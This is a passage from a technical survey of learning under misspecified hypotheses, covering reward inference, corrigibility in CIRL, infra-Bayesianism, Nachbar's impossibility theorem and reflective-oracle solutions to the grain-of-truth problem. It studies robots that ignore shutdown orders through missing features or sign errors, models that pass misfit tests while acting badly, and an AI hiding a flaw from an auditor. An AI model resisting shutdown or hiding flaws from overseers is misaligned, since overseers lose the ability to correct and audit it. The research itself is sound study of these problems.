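These are worst-case results, and a single bad reward function is enough to defeat a guarantee, even one that most people would find implausible, such as a reward of −94 for the first leg of a walk and 100 for the second. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible reward functions might remove such cases, but designers would then have to ensure that the restricted set still contained the true reward, which is again a realizability assumption.

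Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more hopeful in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They too construct small biases that cause arbitrarily large errors, but they also identify assumptions under which the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model. Skalse and Abate object that one of these assumptions, strong log-concavity, is opaque, and that Hong and colleagues do not establish whether it usually holds. They also object to the measure of error, since two reward functions can be numerically close and still rank policies in opposite orders. Better models of people may well improve the inferred rewards in ordinary cases, but neither paper shows how often real human data would produce the cases where small biases cause large errors.

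### Robots that stop deferring

A robot that is unsure what people want has a reason to obey them, because an order is evidence about what they want. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) explains that such a robot would treat a person's attempt to switch it off as evidence that being off is better. But the robot can interpret an order only in terms of the reward functions it considers possible.

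In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study a robot that receives an order at each step, updates its estimate of the person's reward function, and then takes the action that is best under that estimate. The reward is a weighted sum of each action's features, and only the person knows the weights. If the robot's model is right and the person sometimes makes mistakes, the robot can do better than one that always obeys by disobeying orders it judges to be mistaken.

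The same judgment becomes dangerous if a feature is missing. Suppose a self-driving car considers only speed and comfort, and three routes score −1, 0 and 1 on both. No pair of weights makes the middle route the single best choice. An owner might order it because it avoids a school, but the car has no feature for schools, so it will treat the order as a mistake however often the owner repeats it. In simulations with 10 actions and 10 relevant features, Milli and colleagues found that robots with missing features obeyed too little and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than robots that always obeyed.

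*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a numerical example in which a robot ignores an order to shut down. (In CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a robot learns a person's goal while helping to achieve it.) The robot can shut down, which is worth 0, take a safe action worth 1, or take a risky action worth either 2 or −50. The two values of the risky action are equally likely, and only the person knows which is correct. In 10% of robots, a programming error has reversed a sign, so they believe the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both values are higher than 1, so a faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the person orders, even if the order is to shut down.

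The fault and the bad outcome occur together in 0.10 × 0.50 = 5% of cases, which contribute 0.05 × (−50) = −2.5 to the average result. The other cases earn at most 2 each, so the average is at most 0.95 × 2 − 2.5 = −0.6, and the person would be better off without the robot. The faulty robot is uncertain about the reward, as the theory recommends, but it gives the true value of −50 no probability, so it cannot learn that value from any order.

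Carey then adds an override that forces the robot to shut down on command. The person can order the safe action and shut down any robot that tries the risky one. Sound robots score 1 and faulty ones 0, for an average of 0.9. The override fails if a faulty robot can reach its goal by a route that avoids the shutdown button. Rewarding the robot for shutting down doesn't help either, because a large enough reward makes sound robots shut down too.

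*Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL agent will respect shutdown requests if, among other conditions, the person never asks for shutdown unnecessarily and the agent knows what the person has observed. Carey argues that a shutdown button is meant for cases where such assumptions have failed, and that it should depend on one small module that engineers can verify. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) similarly proposes separating safety goals from the task, by giving them their own reward functions that take strict priority. Deference would then no longer depend on what the agent infers about people's wishes, although the safety goals would still have to refer to the right things in its world model.

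### Adding hypotheses and testing for misfit

The obvious repair is to add the missing hypothesis. If the agent in the coin example gives 1% of its prior to a fair coin, its total loss can never exceed that of the truth by more than ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, compared with about 130 extra nats over 1,000 flips without that hypothesis. The simulations by Milli and colleagues support the same strategy for reward features, since extra features did little harm and missing ones did a lot.

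The strategy works only if somebody can think of the right addition, or can work with a class large enough to include it by luck. For models of people, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes two approaches researchers have tried: adding more detail by hand and learning the behavioural model from data. A more flexible model can also make it harder to infer rewards from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's results imply that a class containing every possible planner would fit any behaviour with any reward, so a learner with no missing hypotheses could still learn nothing about what people want.

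An agent might instead detect when its hypotheses fit badly and then defer to people. The bad fit is easy to detect in the coin example, where 500 heads in 1,000 flips would be about 18 standard deviations from what either hypothesis predicts. Milli and colleagues propose a test for robots that choose the reward weights that make the person's orders most likely. If the features are right, such a robot should nearly always follow a person's first order. Their robot therefore obeys its first ten orders, checks what fraction it would have followed if each had been the first, and keeps obeying if that fraction is too low. In simulations, this improved results when features were missing and did not worsen them in the long run when none were.

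Tests for misfit can catch errors that make predictions worse, but the most worrying errors about values may not affect predictions. In Carey's example, a person repeatedly chooses a good action over a bad one, but the robot's model represents both as the same action. The robot predicts the person's choice perfectly, passes the test, and then performs the bad action every time. If the good action is shutting down, the robot will ignore shutdown orders permanently. The traveller who liked detours is a similar case, because the wrong reward fitted all his choices.

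### Infra-Bayesianism

When the truth is missing from an agent's hypotheses, learning theorists usually assume nothing about the environment and guarantee only that the agent will do nearly as well as the best strategy in some class. The log-loss bound is such a guarantee for predictions. Kosoy and Pathak explain why guarantees for actions are much harder to get. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among options and sees only the outcome of the one it chose. Guarantees are possible when the class contains few strategies, but the shortfall from the best strategy grows with the square root of the number of strategies, and there are impossibility proofs for infinite classes.

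Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and collaborators have developed since 2020, allows a hypothesis to describe only part of the world, whereas an ordinary hypothesis gives a probability to every event. For example, an infra-Bayesian hypothesis may specify that every second bit in a sequence is 0 and leave the other bits unspecified. Mathematically, it is the set of all probability distributions that satisfy its description. A partial description can be true even if the world is far too complicated for the agent to model in full.

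Since such a hypothesis does not give the agent a single expected reward for each arm, the agent uses the worst one. If *h*(*x*) is the set of distributions that hypothesis *h* allows for arm *x*, and *r* is the reward for an outcome *y*, the value of the arm is

$$v_h(x)=\min_{P\in h(x)}\;\sum_{y}P(y)\,r(x,y)$$

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple bandit example. One arm gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and another does so with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities may change at every step, and an adversary may control them. The infra-Bayesian agent compares the guaranteed values, 0.3 and 0.4, and always picks the second arm. It would not switch even if the first arm kept giving more reward, since the adversary might lower that arm's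 probability once it switched. A Bayesian with a uniform prior over the allowed values would also pick the second arm, but some other priors would favour the first.

An infra-Bayesian agent can also learn which partial description is true. Kosoy introduced this kind of bandit in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), and Appel and Kosoy later studied more general decision problems in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025). The standard of success is regret, the gap between what the learner earns in *T* rounds and *T* times the best guaranteed value under the true description:

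$$R_T=T\max_x v_{h^*}(x)-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(x_t,y_t)\Big]$$

Here *h*\* is the true description, and the last term is the learner's expected total reward. In Kosoy and Pathak's version, each description is a set of linear constraints that connect the chosen arm to its average outcome. Their simplest algorithm keeps a set of outcomes it treats as possible and picks the arm with the best guaranteed reward over that set. It plays the arm many times and averages the outcomes. If the average falls inside the set, the reward was at least the guaranteed amount. If it falls outside, the algorithm enlarges the set to include it. Each enlargement increases the set's volume by a constant factor, so only a few can occur.

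This algorithm's regret grows roughly as *T*^(2/3). A refined version reduces this to roughly √*T*, which is the best possible apart from logarithmic factors, and runs in time polynomial in the size of the problem. Over 10,000 rounds, √*T* is 100, so the average regret per round would be about 0.01 times a factor that depends on the problem. Kosoy and Pathak also prove that several small generalisations are NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient algorithm for them. They call their result a small step toward the learners that alignment may need.

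Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. In their main experiment, an agent chooses between two arms, one that pays off 70% of the time and one that pays off 30% of the time. In risky worlds, the better-paying arm also has a small chance of a catastrophic loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent prepares for the worst instead of assigning a probability to the world being risky. They compared it with Bayesian agents that always chose the arm with the higher expected reward.

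| True share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian with a 99% prior on risky | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian with a 1% prior on risky | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian with a 1% prior on risky | 0.4 | 1.5% |

Caution saved the agent from disaster when risky worlds were common, but made its median regret about 100 times higher when they were rare. The experiment does not test what happens when the truth is missing from an agent's hypotheses, because the Bayesian agent that did badly gave risky worlds a probability of 1%, so its hypotheses included the right kind of world. It did badly because its prior was bad and its mistake was too damaging to learn from. Aryal and colleagues add that their agent handles only small sets of hypotheses and only choices without lasting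 consequences, and that its regret still grows in proportion to time.

Infra-Bayesianism also weakens the realizability assumption without removing it. Kosoy and Pathak's guarantee requires a true partial description in the learner's class, and it is only as strong as that description. If the best true description allows almost anything, the guaranteed value may be close to the worst possible reward. The learner in their bandits also already knows the reward function and is uncertain only about outcomes, so a robot like Carey's, with the wrong sign in its reward function, would maximise the worst-case value of the wrong quantity.

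## The grain-of-truth problem between agents that predict each other

In matching pennies, two players each turn a coin to heads or tails at the same moment. Nora wins if the coins match, and Leo wins if they differ. Suppose each player uses a computer program that has access to the other program's code. Nora's program could run Leo's and pick the same side, while Leo's could run Nora's and pick the opposite. If both did this, each simulation would start another without end, and neither program would ever pick a side. Wyeth and colleagues compare this to the scene in *The Princess Bride* in which Vizzini tries to guess which cup Westley has poisoned by reasoning about what Westley expects him to think.

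Even a device that could predict any ordinary program would not help. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) explains that such a device could not predict a program that has access to the same device, because that program could look up the prediction and do the opposite.

A Bayesian player does not have to run the opponent's code. It can spread its probability over a class of strategies, where a strategy gives the odds of each next move after every possible history. But the same difficulty returns for the class as a whole, because a best response to beliefs over the class may lie outside it. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class 𝒫 for which this does not happen:

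$$BR(w)\cap\mathcal P\neq\varnothing$$

Here *w* is a prior over the strategies in 𝒫, and BR(w) is the set of strategies with the highest expected utility against an opponent drawn from *w*.

### What a grain of truth guarantees

Kalai and Lehrer's 1993 theorem is the main reason for wanting such a class. It concerns players who repeat one game forever, see each other's moves after every round and discount later rewards. Each player knows its own payoffs and best-responds to beliefs that contain a grain of truth.

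The theorem concludes that play comes to resemble an epsilon-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than ε by changing strategy alone. If σ is the list of all the strategies and U_i is player *i*'s expected utility, this means that for every player *i* and every alternative strategy σ′_i,

$$U_i(\sigma_i',\sigma_{-i})\le U_i(\sigma)+\varepsilon$$

where σ_{−i} stands for the other players' strategies. However small ε is, there comes a time after which the odds of future play are, with high probability, close to those in some equilibrium of this kind.

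The players learn to predict each other because of the log-loss bound on Bayesian forecasts. Nora's total log loss can exceed that of someone who knows Leo's strategy by at most a fixed amount, so her forecasts must become nearly as good as that person's. Once both players respond optimally to nearly correct forecasts, neither can gain much by changing strategy.

*Belief Learning*, a survey article by the economist John Nachbar, adds two qualifications. The players reach an equilibrium of the repeated game as a whole, but that game may have very many equilibria, and the theorem does not predict which one they reach. The players also learn only about what happens, so Nora may keep a bargain forever because she wrongly believes that Leo would punish a breach, and she never finds out that she is wrong because she never breaks it.

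### A small class that works

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player cooperates or defects. Suppose mutual cooperation earns each player 3 and mutual defection earns each 1, while a lone defector earns 5 and the other player 0. The game repeats forever, and each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. These payoffs are invented, but the following class of strategies comes from the literature. Strategy *g_t* cooperates until either *t* rounds have passed or the other player defects, and then defects forever. The class also includes *g_∞*, which never defects first.

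Suppose Nora puts nearly all her probability on *g_10*, which defects from round 11, and *g_∞*. If nobody has defected by round 10, her total reward from then on depends on her plan as follows:

| Nora's plan | If Leo plays *g_10* | If Leo plays *g_∞* |
|---|---|---|
| Defect from round 10 | 14 | 14 |
| Defect from round 11 | 12 | 15.6 |
| Never defect first | 11.1 | 30 |

If she thinks Leo is more than about 15% likely to play *g_∞*, she should also play *g_∞* and never defect first. Otherwise she should play *g_9*, defecting one round before she expects Leo to. Both strategies belong to the class.

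The same holds for any other prior over the class. Once either player defects, every strategy in the class defects forever, so the only sensible reply is to defect. Until then, both players have only cooperated, so a player only has to choose when to defect first, if at all, and each choice corresponds to one of the *g_t*. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, note that two such players either cooperate forever or, from some round on, both defect forever.

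The next example adds tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Nora thinks Leo is 90% likely to play *g_0*, which always defects, and 10% likely to play tit-for-tat. If she cooperates in the first round and then plays whatever works best against the policy Leo has revealed, she can expect 11.1. If she always defects, she can expect 10.4. Her best plan, worth about 11.9, is to defect in the first round and see what Leo does. If he also defected, she keeps defecting. If he cooperated, he must be playing tit-for-tat, so she cooperates in the second round, accepting a reward of 0 to restore cooperation.

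Nora's plan is not in the enlarged class, because no *g_t* ever cooperates after defecting, and tit-for-tat never opens with a defection. Other priors might keep the best response in the class, but this is no longer guaranteed for every prior. Adding Nora's plan to the class may not restore the guarantee, because, according to MIRI, such additions usually create a new best response that is again missing from the class.

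### Why the easy answers fail

A class can satisfy the condition trivially if it contains only one strategy for each player and those strategies form a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, each player would be sure that the other flips a fair coin, which makes flipping a fair coin a best response. But these players have nothing to learn, and the model does not explain how they came to be sure. Wyeth and colleagues point out that in rock-paper-scissors, someone who has often seen an opponent choose rock might well choose paper, and has no obvious reason to randomise as the equilibrium requires.

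The class of all strategies, by contrast, contains every best response, but it is uncountable, and a prior can give positive probability to only countably many strategies. Whatever rule Nora uses to forecast Leo's coin, one possible strategy for Leo always plays the side she considers less likely. Against that strategy, she would never give his actual move more than a 50% chance, even though the strategy makes it certain. So no beliefs can make every strategy learnable.

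Classes of intermediate size tend to fail as tit-for-tat did. Suppose each player believes that the other is flipping a coin with a fixed but unknown bias. If Nora starts by treating all biases as equally likely and sees seven heads in ten rounds, she puts the chance of another head at 8/12 and plays heads with certainty. Once tails outnumber heads, she plays tails with certainty. Her choices depend on the earlier rounds, as do Leo's, so neither player is using the fixed-bias coin that the other expects. Nachbar (2003), in a working version of *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, remarks that it is as though each player were certain of being the more sophisticated one. Similarly, if each player believes that the other remembers only the last *k* rounds, the best response requires a longer memory.

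### Nachbar's impossibility theorem

Nachbar proved that this pattern is general. Wyeth and colleagues state the result as four conditions that no class can satisfy together in certain games:

- Learnability: if the players use strategies from the class, each learns to predict the other's moves.
- Caution and symmetry: if the class contains a strategy, it also contains simple variations on it, such as the same strategy with heads and tails exchanged.
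- Purity: for every strategy that randomises, the class contains a deterministic one that only ever picks moves to which the first gives more than some fixed probability.
- Consistency: the class always contains a response that is at least nearly the best.

Matching pennies shows how the conditions conflict. Suppose all four hold and Nora plays a best response from the class. By purity, the class contains a deterministic strategy that only picks moves she makes with probability above, say, 10%. By caution and symmetry, it also contains a strategy for Leo that always plays the opposite of that one. If Leo uses this strategy, which Nachbar calls the "evil twin" of Nora's, learnability implies that she comes to predict him. She then knows which of her two moves will lose, but her strategy still makes that move more than 10% of the time, so it is not a best response.

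The published version, *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2005), draws a stronger conclusion. If the anticipated strategies are learnable and varied enough, neither player anticipates *any* of the other's best responses.

The theorem, in the form Wyeth and colleagues give, covers only games that meet two conditions. No player may have a move that is at least as good as the alternatives whatever the other player does. The most a player can guarantee with a fixed move must also be less than they could get by knowing the probabilities of the opponent's moves. Matching pennies meets the second condition because a fixed move guarantees nothing, while a player who knows those probabilities can win at least half the time. The prisoner's dilemma fails the first because defecting is always better within a single round, so the class of *g_t* strategies does not contradict the theorem.

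Learnability is open to dispute because it covers every combination of strategies in the class, including those no rational player would use. Norman (2022) shows that convergence to equilibrium requires only that optimal play be learnable. This weaker condition is compatible with consistency in many of the games that Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games, where players do best by matching each other's choices.

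The reflective-oracle solution gives up purity, which looks like a technical condition. Caution and symmetry are harder to drop. Any class of strategies defined by a shared limit on complexity automatically satisfies Nachbar's version of them, and so does the class of all computable strategies. A player who rejects them must have ruled out simple variations on strategies that it takes seriously. Nachbar regards this as building part of an equilibrium into the players' beliefs before they have learned anything, though he allows that his conditions may together be too strong to require of sensible beliefs.

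Play can converge without the consistent beliefs that a solution to the grain-of-truth problem requires. For example, players who each assume that the other's moves are drawn from a fixed probability distribution have inconsistent beliefs, yet variants of their learning rule reach equilibrium in many games. The forum post *Fixed points in mortal population games* overstates the case when it says that learning fails whenever the grain-of-truth requirement is not met, because Kalai and Lehrer's condition is sufficient for learning but not necessary.

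### Private tastes in matching pennies

In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, Foster and Young (2001) reach a negative result without restricting the players' beliefs or learning rules. In their version of matching pennies, the loser buys the winner an ice cream cone, a milkshake, a coke or a bag of chips, depending on how the coins land. Each player's tastes are private and fixed, drawn at random from a continuous range before the game begins.

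Suppose Leo values most wins at 1 and every loss at −1, but winning with heads is worth 1.003 to him. If *p* is his forecast of the chance that Nora plays heads, he is indifferent between his two moves only when

$$1.003(1-p)-p=p-(1-p)$$

which gives *p* = 2.003/4.003, or about 0.50037. At any other forecast, one move is better and a strictly rational player chooses it every time. Leo's forecast depends only on his initial beliefs and the rounds played so far. There are only countably many finite histories, so his forecast has only countably many possible values. The chance that randomly drawn tastes make him exactly indifferent at any of them is zero.

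So Leo never randomises, and by the same argument neither does Nora. If both forecast well, Nora will match Leo's side and Leo will avoid hers. They cannot both succeed, so in every round at least one of their forecasts is badly wrong.

This argument assumes that the players care only about the current round. The proof is longer for players who care about the future. The game is nearly zero-sum, and either player can secure an average payoff close to zero by flipping a fair coin. If both predict well, neither can expect to win much more than that, and neither can favour one side heavily without being exploited by the other. Both would therefore have to randomise for many rounds in a row, which again requires a coincidence of probability zero.

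The standard of prediction in the theorem is fairly lenient. If *p_t* is a player's forecast of the opponent's odds in round *t*, and *q_t* is the odds with which the opponent really chooses, the player learns to predict if

$$\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}|p_t-q_t|^2=0$$

This standard allows mistakes if they become rare enough. Foster and Young prove that when the variation in payoffs is small, for almost all payoffs at least one player never meets the standard and play never comes close to a Nash equilibrium. According to the published abstract, the predictions are substantially wrong "a positive fraction of the time".

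Exact optimisation is the easiest assumption to question, since a player who ignored payoff differences of a thousandth could randomise. The assumption of continuous payoffs matters too. *Belief Learning* explains that if there is a positive probability that the game is ordinary matching pennies, and players who best-respond also learn to predict each other, their play approaches fair coin flips when they are actually playing that game. The reflective-oracle solution also excludes arbitrary real-valued changes to the payoffs.

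The severity of the failure is also debatable. Leo may put the chance that Nora plays heads at 50% when her tastes make her certain to do so. Foster and Young count this as an error, but it may be the best forecast available to anyone who does not know her tastes. The long-run frequencies of play can even approach the equilibrium frequencies, so an outside observer might see nothing wrong.

### People and machines that model each other

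An AI system is in the same position as these players whenever the people and other AI systems around it adjust their behaviour to what they expect it to do. According to MIRI, game theory before 2016 had no method for designing agents that do well in complex repeated games against opponents of similar strength.

The difficulty also affects systems that learn goals from people. Suppose a household robot infers its owner's tastes from the owner's choices. An owner who knows this may choose an unusually quiet vacuum cleaner to teach the robot that noise matters. If none of the robot's hypotheses allow for teaching, it will overestimate how much the owner dislikes noise. If it expects teaching, it will discount the choice, so an owner who anticipates that will exaggerate further. A proof that the robot learns the right goal would normally assume that its hypotheses include the way the owner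 actually chooses, but how the owner chooses depends on the robot.

The owner and the robot both want the lesson to succeed, so their problem is more like a coordination game than matching pennies, and Norman's result gives some reason for hope. Overseeing a hostile system is closer to matching pennies. Suppose an AI writes two files, an auditor has time to read only one, and the AI tries to hide a flaw in the one the auditor won't read. The auditor may never learn to predict the AI, but choosing a file at random catches half of the attempts on average and misses the other half, whatever the AI believes. Some guarantees therefore don't require a grain of truth.

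A common reply is that people are not ideal reasoners, so a model of them can stop the regress early. *Risk sensitivity and theory of mind in human coordination* uses the level-k model to describe how people guess what others will do. A level-0 player does not think about the others, and a player at each higher level responds optimally to the level below. In a typical guessing game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players average 50, a level-1 player picks about 33 and a level-2 player about 22, while players who reasoned without limit would all pick 0. *Exploring a Dualism of Human Rationality* counts such games as evidence that human reasoning is bounded.

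An AI could then include reasoning levels 0 to 5 among its hypotheses and respond to whichever level it observes. Its own strategy would lie outside that class, but this would not make its predictions less accurate if no person reasoned beyond level 5. The problem would reduce to realizability for a single agent. Wyeth and colleagues agree that limited computing power must stop people from reasoning about each other's reasoning indefinitely.

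The reply is convincing for many everyday dealings with people, but it doesn't cover two AI systems that reason to the same depth, and people who consult AI systems may reason more deeply than the model allows. It also requires the AI to reason more deeply than the people it deals with. This is a problem for the people who supervise the AI, because they need to predict it, and in this model its strategy is always at least one level beyond theirs.

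## The reflective-oracle solution and its limits

Nora's and Leo's programs never finished because each had to run the other. A reflective oracle is an idealised device that answers questions about programs, including programs that use the oracle. Nora's program can therefore query the oracle about Leo's instead of running it. Wyeth and colleagues trace the idea to 2015 work by Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano. In 2016, Leike and colleagues used reflective oracles to build the first large class with a grain of truth.

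### An oracle that may randomise

The programs in question can toss coins and consult the oracle. A query consists of a program *T*, an input *x* and a threshold *p*, and it asks whether *T* outputs 1 on that input with a probability above *p*. Let O(T, x, p) be the probability that the oracle answers yes. The oracle is reflective if it obeys two rules for every query:

$$P(T(x)=1)>p\;\Rightarrow\;O(T,x,p)=1$$

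$$P(T(x)=0)>1-p\;\Rightarrow\;O(T,x,p)=0$$

In every other case the oracle may answer yes or no, or choose at random. These cases arise when *p* equals the true probability, and can also arise when a program sometimes runs forever. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise never stops. The oracle must answer yes for thresholds below 0.3 and no for thresholds above 0.5, but any answer is allowed in between. Wyeth and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which the oracle has a single cut-off in that range and may randomise only there. A cut-off of 0.4 treats the program as if it output 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 with probability 0.6, which splits the missing 0.2 between the two outputs.

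The oracle's freedom to randomise prevents a contradiction. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with a probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability *r*, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − *r*. If 1 − *r* were above 1/2, the first rule would force *r* to be 1, but then 1 − *r* would be 0. If 1 − *r* were below 1/2, the second rule would force *r* to be 0, but then 1 − *r* would be 1. Only *r* = 1/2 remains, so every reflective oracle must answer this query with a fair coin toss.

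The same reasoning applies to matching pennies. Nora's program queries the oracle about whether Leo's is more likely to play heads, and plays whichever side the oracle indicates. Leo's program makes the same query about hers and plays the opposite side. If Leo's program were even slightly more likely to play heads, Nora's would always play heads, so Leo's would always play tails, which is a contradiction. Assuming it is more likely to play tails leads to a contradiction in the same way. Both programs must therefore play heads exactly half the time, which is the Nash equilibrium. They also finish, since neither runs the other.

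### What "limit-computable" means

The original proof that reflective oracles exist relies on a fixed-point theorem, which guarantees a consistent set of answers but gives no way to find them. No ordinary program can compute those answers exactly, but Leike and colleagues prove that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable. This means a program can produce an endless series of guesses that converge on the right answer, though there is no general way to tell how close the current guess is.

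A simpler limit-computable question is whether a given program ever stops. One can answer "no" while the program is running and switch to "yes" if it stops. The answer changes at most once and ends up correct, but someone who has seen "no" for a year can't be sure it is final.

Leike and colleagues' procedure works in stages. At stage *k* it assigns approximate answers to the first *k* queries, runs the programs in those queries for *k* steps, and checks whether the answers break either rule. If they pass, it makes them more precise and adds another query. If no extension passes, it goes back and tries different answers. Each stage has finitely many options, so the procedure returns to each stage only finitely often, and the answers eventually settle.

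### Building the class

The class 𝒫 contains every strategy that a coin-tossing program can carry out using one fixed reflective oracle. It includes all computable strategies, such as tit-for-tat and Nora's plan against it. The class is countable because every program is a finite text, and one can list all such texts.

Programs that sometimes run forever would normally be a problem for the list, because they do not always choose a move and nobody has a method for removing them all. The oracle repairs them by assigning the missing probability to moves. A player can then find the repaired probability of a move by binary search, asking the oracle whether it is above 1/2, then above 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and so on. Ten queries narrow it to an interval of width 1/1,024.

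The next step is to show that a Bayesian forecast over the class also belongs to the class. If a prior gives each strategy π a positive weight *w*_π, the forecast for a sequence of Leo's moves *m* is

$$\zeta(m)=\sum_{\pi\in\mathcal P}w_\pi\,\pi(m)$$

where π(m) is the probability that π makes those moves, given what it has seen. With the oracle, a program can calculate this sum to any precision and choose moves with the resulting probabilities, so the mixture ζ is itself a strategy in 𝒫.

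Priors that favour short programs are harder to handle because a program can approximate their weights only from below, and the weights may add up to less than 1. Wyeth and colleagues handle this with a program that has access to its own code. To update its forecast, the program must divide by the probability it gave to the moves so far, which it gets by querying the oracle about its own code. The resulting strategy gives every sequence of moves at least *w*_π times the probability that π gives it, and the log-loss bound follows from this inequality.

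The last step is to find a best response to these forecasts inside the class. Let V(heads) and V(tails) be the rewards that Nora can expect after each move if she plays optimally from then on, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. She can calculate both to any precision, but if they are exactly equal, no number of digits will prove it, and a program that waited for a difference would never move. Nora's program therefore asks the oracle about another program, which outputs 1 with probability

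$$\tfrac12\big[V(\text{heads})-V(\text{tails})+1\big]$$

It plays heads if the oracle answers that this probability is above 1/2, and tails otherwise. If the values are 0.6 and 0.5, the probability is 0.55 and the oracle must answer yes. If the two values are equal, the probability is exactly 1/2, and the oracle may answer either way because both moves are optimal.

Nora's best response is therefore a program with access to the oracle, so it belongs to 𝒫, and Leo's prior gives it positive probability. The same holds with the players swapped, so both have a grain of truth.

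### Why the impossibility theorems do not apply

This class meets three of Nachbar's four conditions. The mixture makes the strategies learnable, each player has a best response in the class, and swapping heads and tails in any program leaves it in the class. The class fails the remaining condition, purity, because some of its randomising strategies have no suitable deterministic counterpart.

Wyeth and colleagues show this with a strategy that works through the list of programs. In round *t* it asks the oracle which move the *t*-th program is more likely to make, and makes the other one. Every deterministic strategy in 𝒫 appears somewhere on the list. In that program's round, the deterministic strategy makes a move that their strategy is certain to avoid, so it cannot be the counterpart that purity requires. Nachbar's construction of the "evil twin" that always beats Nora's strategy depends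 on such a counterpart.

Foster and Young argue that exact ties between Leo's moves have probability zero. The reflective-oracle solution avoids this argument in two ways. First, payoffs must be computable, and there are only countably many computable numbers. Second, the oracle can make ties happen. Leo's forecast is an average over many programs, including some that never halt, and the oracle can divide their missing probability so that his forecast is exactly 2.003/4.003, the value at which he is indifferent.

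The two results do not conflict. Foster and Young's theorem holds for almost all payoffs in a continuous range, so it can fail on a countable set, which has probability zero under a continuous distribution. The reflective-oracle solution works for payoffs in such a set. Restricting payoffs this way seems reasonable for players that are programs, since a program could not store an arbitrary real number. The solution is less satisfying as an explanation of how people come to randomise, because it depends on an oracle that produces exact ties.

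### What changed between 2016 and 2025

The 2016 paper showed that a limit-computable reflective oracle exists and carried out the construction for environments, meaning everything a single agent interacts with, including other agents. It stated in one sentence that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem "immediately implies" convergence when Bayesian players repeatedly play a game they know.

Leike and Taylor, two of the earlier paper's three authors, wrote the 2025 paper with Wyeth and Hutter. The 2025 paper says that this step had been neither correctly formulated nor proved. The earlier paper had not explicitly constructed the class of strategies that the theorem needs, and it had wrongly claimed that every player must know that the others are Bayesian.

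Wyeth and colleagues supply the class and prove that if the players in a computable repeated game forecast one another with ζ and respond optimally, then with probability 1 their play eventually comes close to that of an epsilon-Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care very little about the future end up choosing heads or tails with nearly equal probability. This is surprising because a Bayesian always has some best response that doesn't randomise, but such responses typically lie outside the class, and the best responses inside it use the oracle's coin tosses to break ties. The new paper also extends the oracle directly to games with more than two moves, which the earlier paper could treat only by encoding moves as strings of bits.

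### When players do not know the game

Kalai and Lehrer's players know their payoffs and see every move. Leike and colleagues also consider players who do not know what game they are in, or even that anyone else is playing. They show that such players can have a grain of truth and still never reach an equilibrium.

The cause is a dogmatic prior, which gives very high probability to getting zero reward forever after any departure from a particular strategy. Suppose, as in the paper's example, that two players of matching pennies each follow a fixed pattern. Nora repeats heads, heads, tails, while Leo always plays heads. Nora wins 2/3 of the rounds and Leo wins 1/3. Nora could win every round by always playing heads, and Leo could do so by repeating tails, tails, heads. Neither tries, because each believes that any change would end their rewards for good.

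Suppose, for illustration, that Leo gives 99% to the ruinous hypothesis and 1% to the truth, and that each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. On a scale where winning every round is worth 1, continuing to play heads is always worth at least about 0.30 to him. Any change is worth at most 0.01, since there is only a 1% chance that it would not ruin him. As long as Leo plays heads, both hypotheses predict exactly what he sees, so Bayes' rule leaves the odds at 99 to 1 however many rounds he plays.

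In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) prove a broad version of this result. For any game and any set of deterministic strategies, there are beliefs that make every player's strategy optimal and that nothing the players see ever contradicts. So if players don't know the payoffs, equilibrium with respect to their own beliefs rules out almost nothing. Players who know the payoffs, as in Kalai and Lehrer's setting, cannot believe in a punishment that the game does not contain.

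### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling restores convergence by making players explore. Each player draws one hypothesis at random, according to the player's current probabilities, and acts as if it were true instead of averaging over all the hypotheses. The player keeps to that hypothesis long enough to cover most of the future that matters to them, then draws again. With Leo's discount factor, 44 rounds cover 99% of that future.

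Leo would need 100 draws on average to get the true hypothesis, which would take about 4,400 rounds. He would then play the winning pattern, and his first win would refute the belief that any change brings zero reward forever.

Leike and colleagues conclude that in any computable game, if all the players use Thompson sampling over the reflective-oracle class, the probability that each is within ε of a best response tends to 1. The players' strategies are limit-computable. But the players learn only about situations that arise, so they may respond badly if something pushes them into an unfamiliar one. Wyeth and colleagues add that the prior's weights must sum to 1, or drawing a hypothesis may fail. This condition excludes the usual simplicity-based priors unless someone finds a way to complete them.

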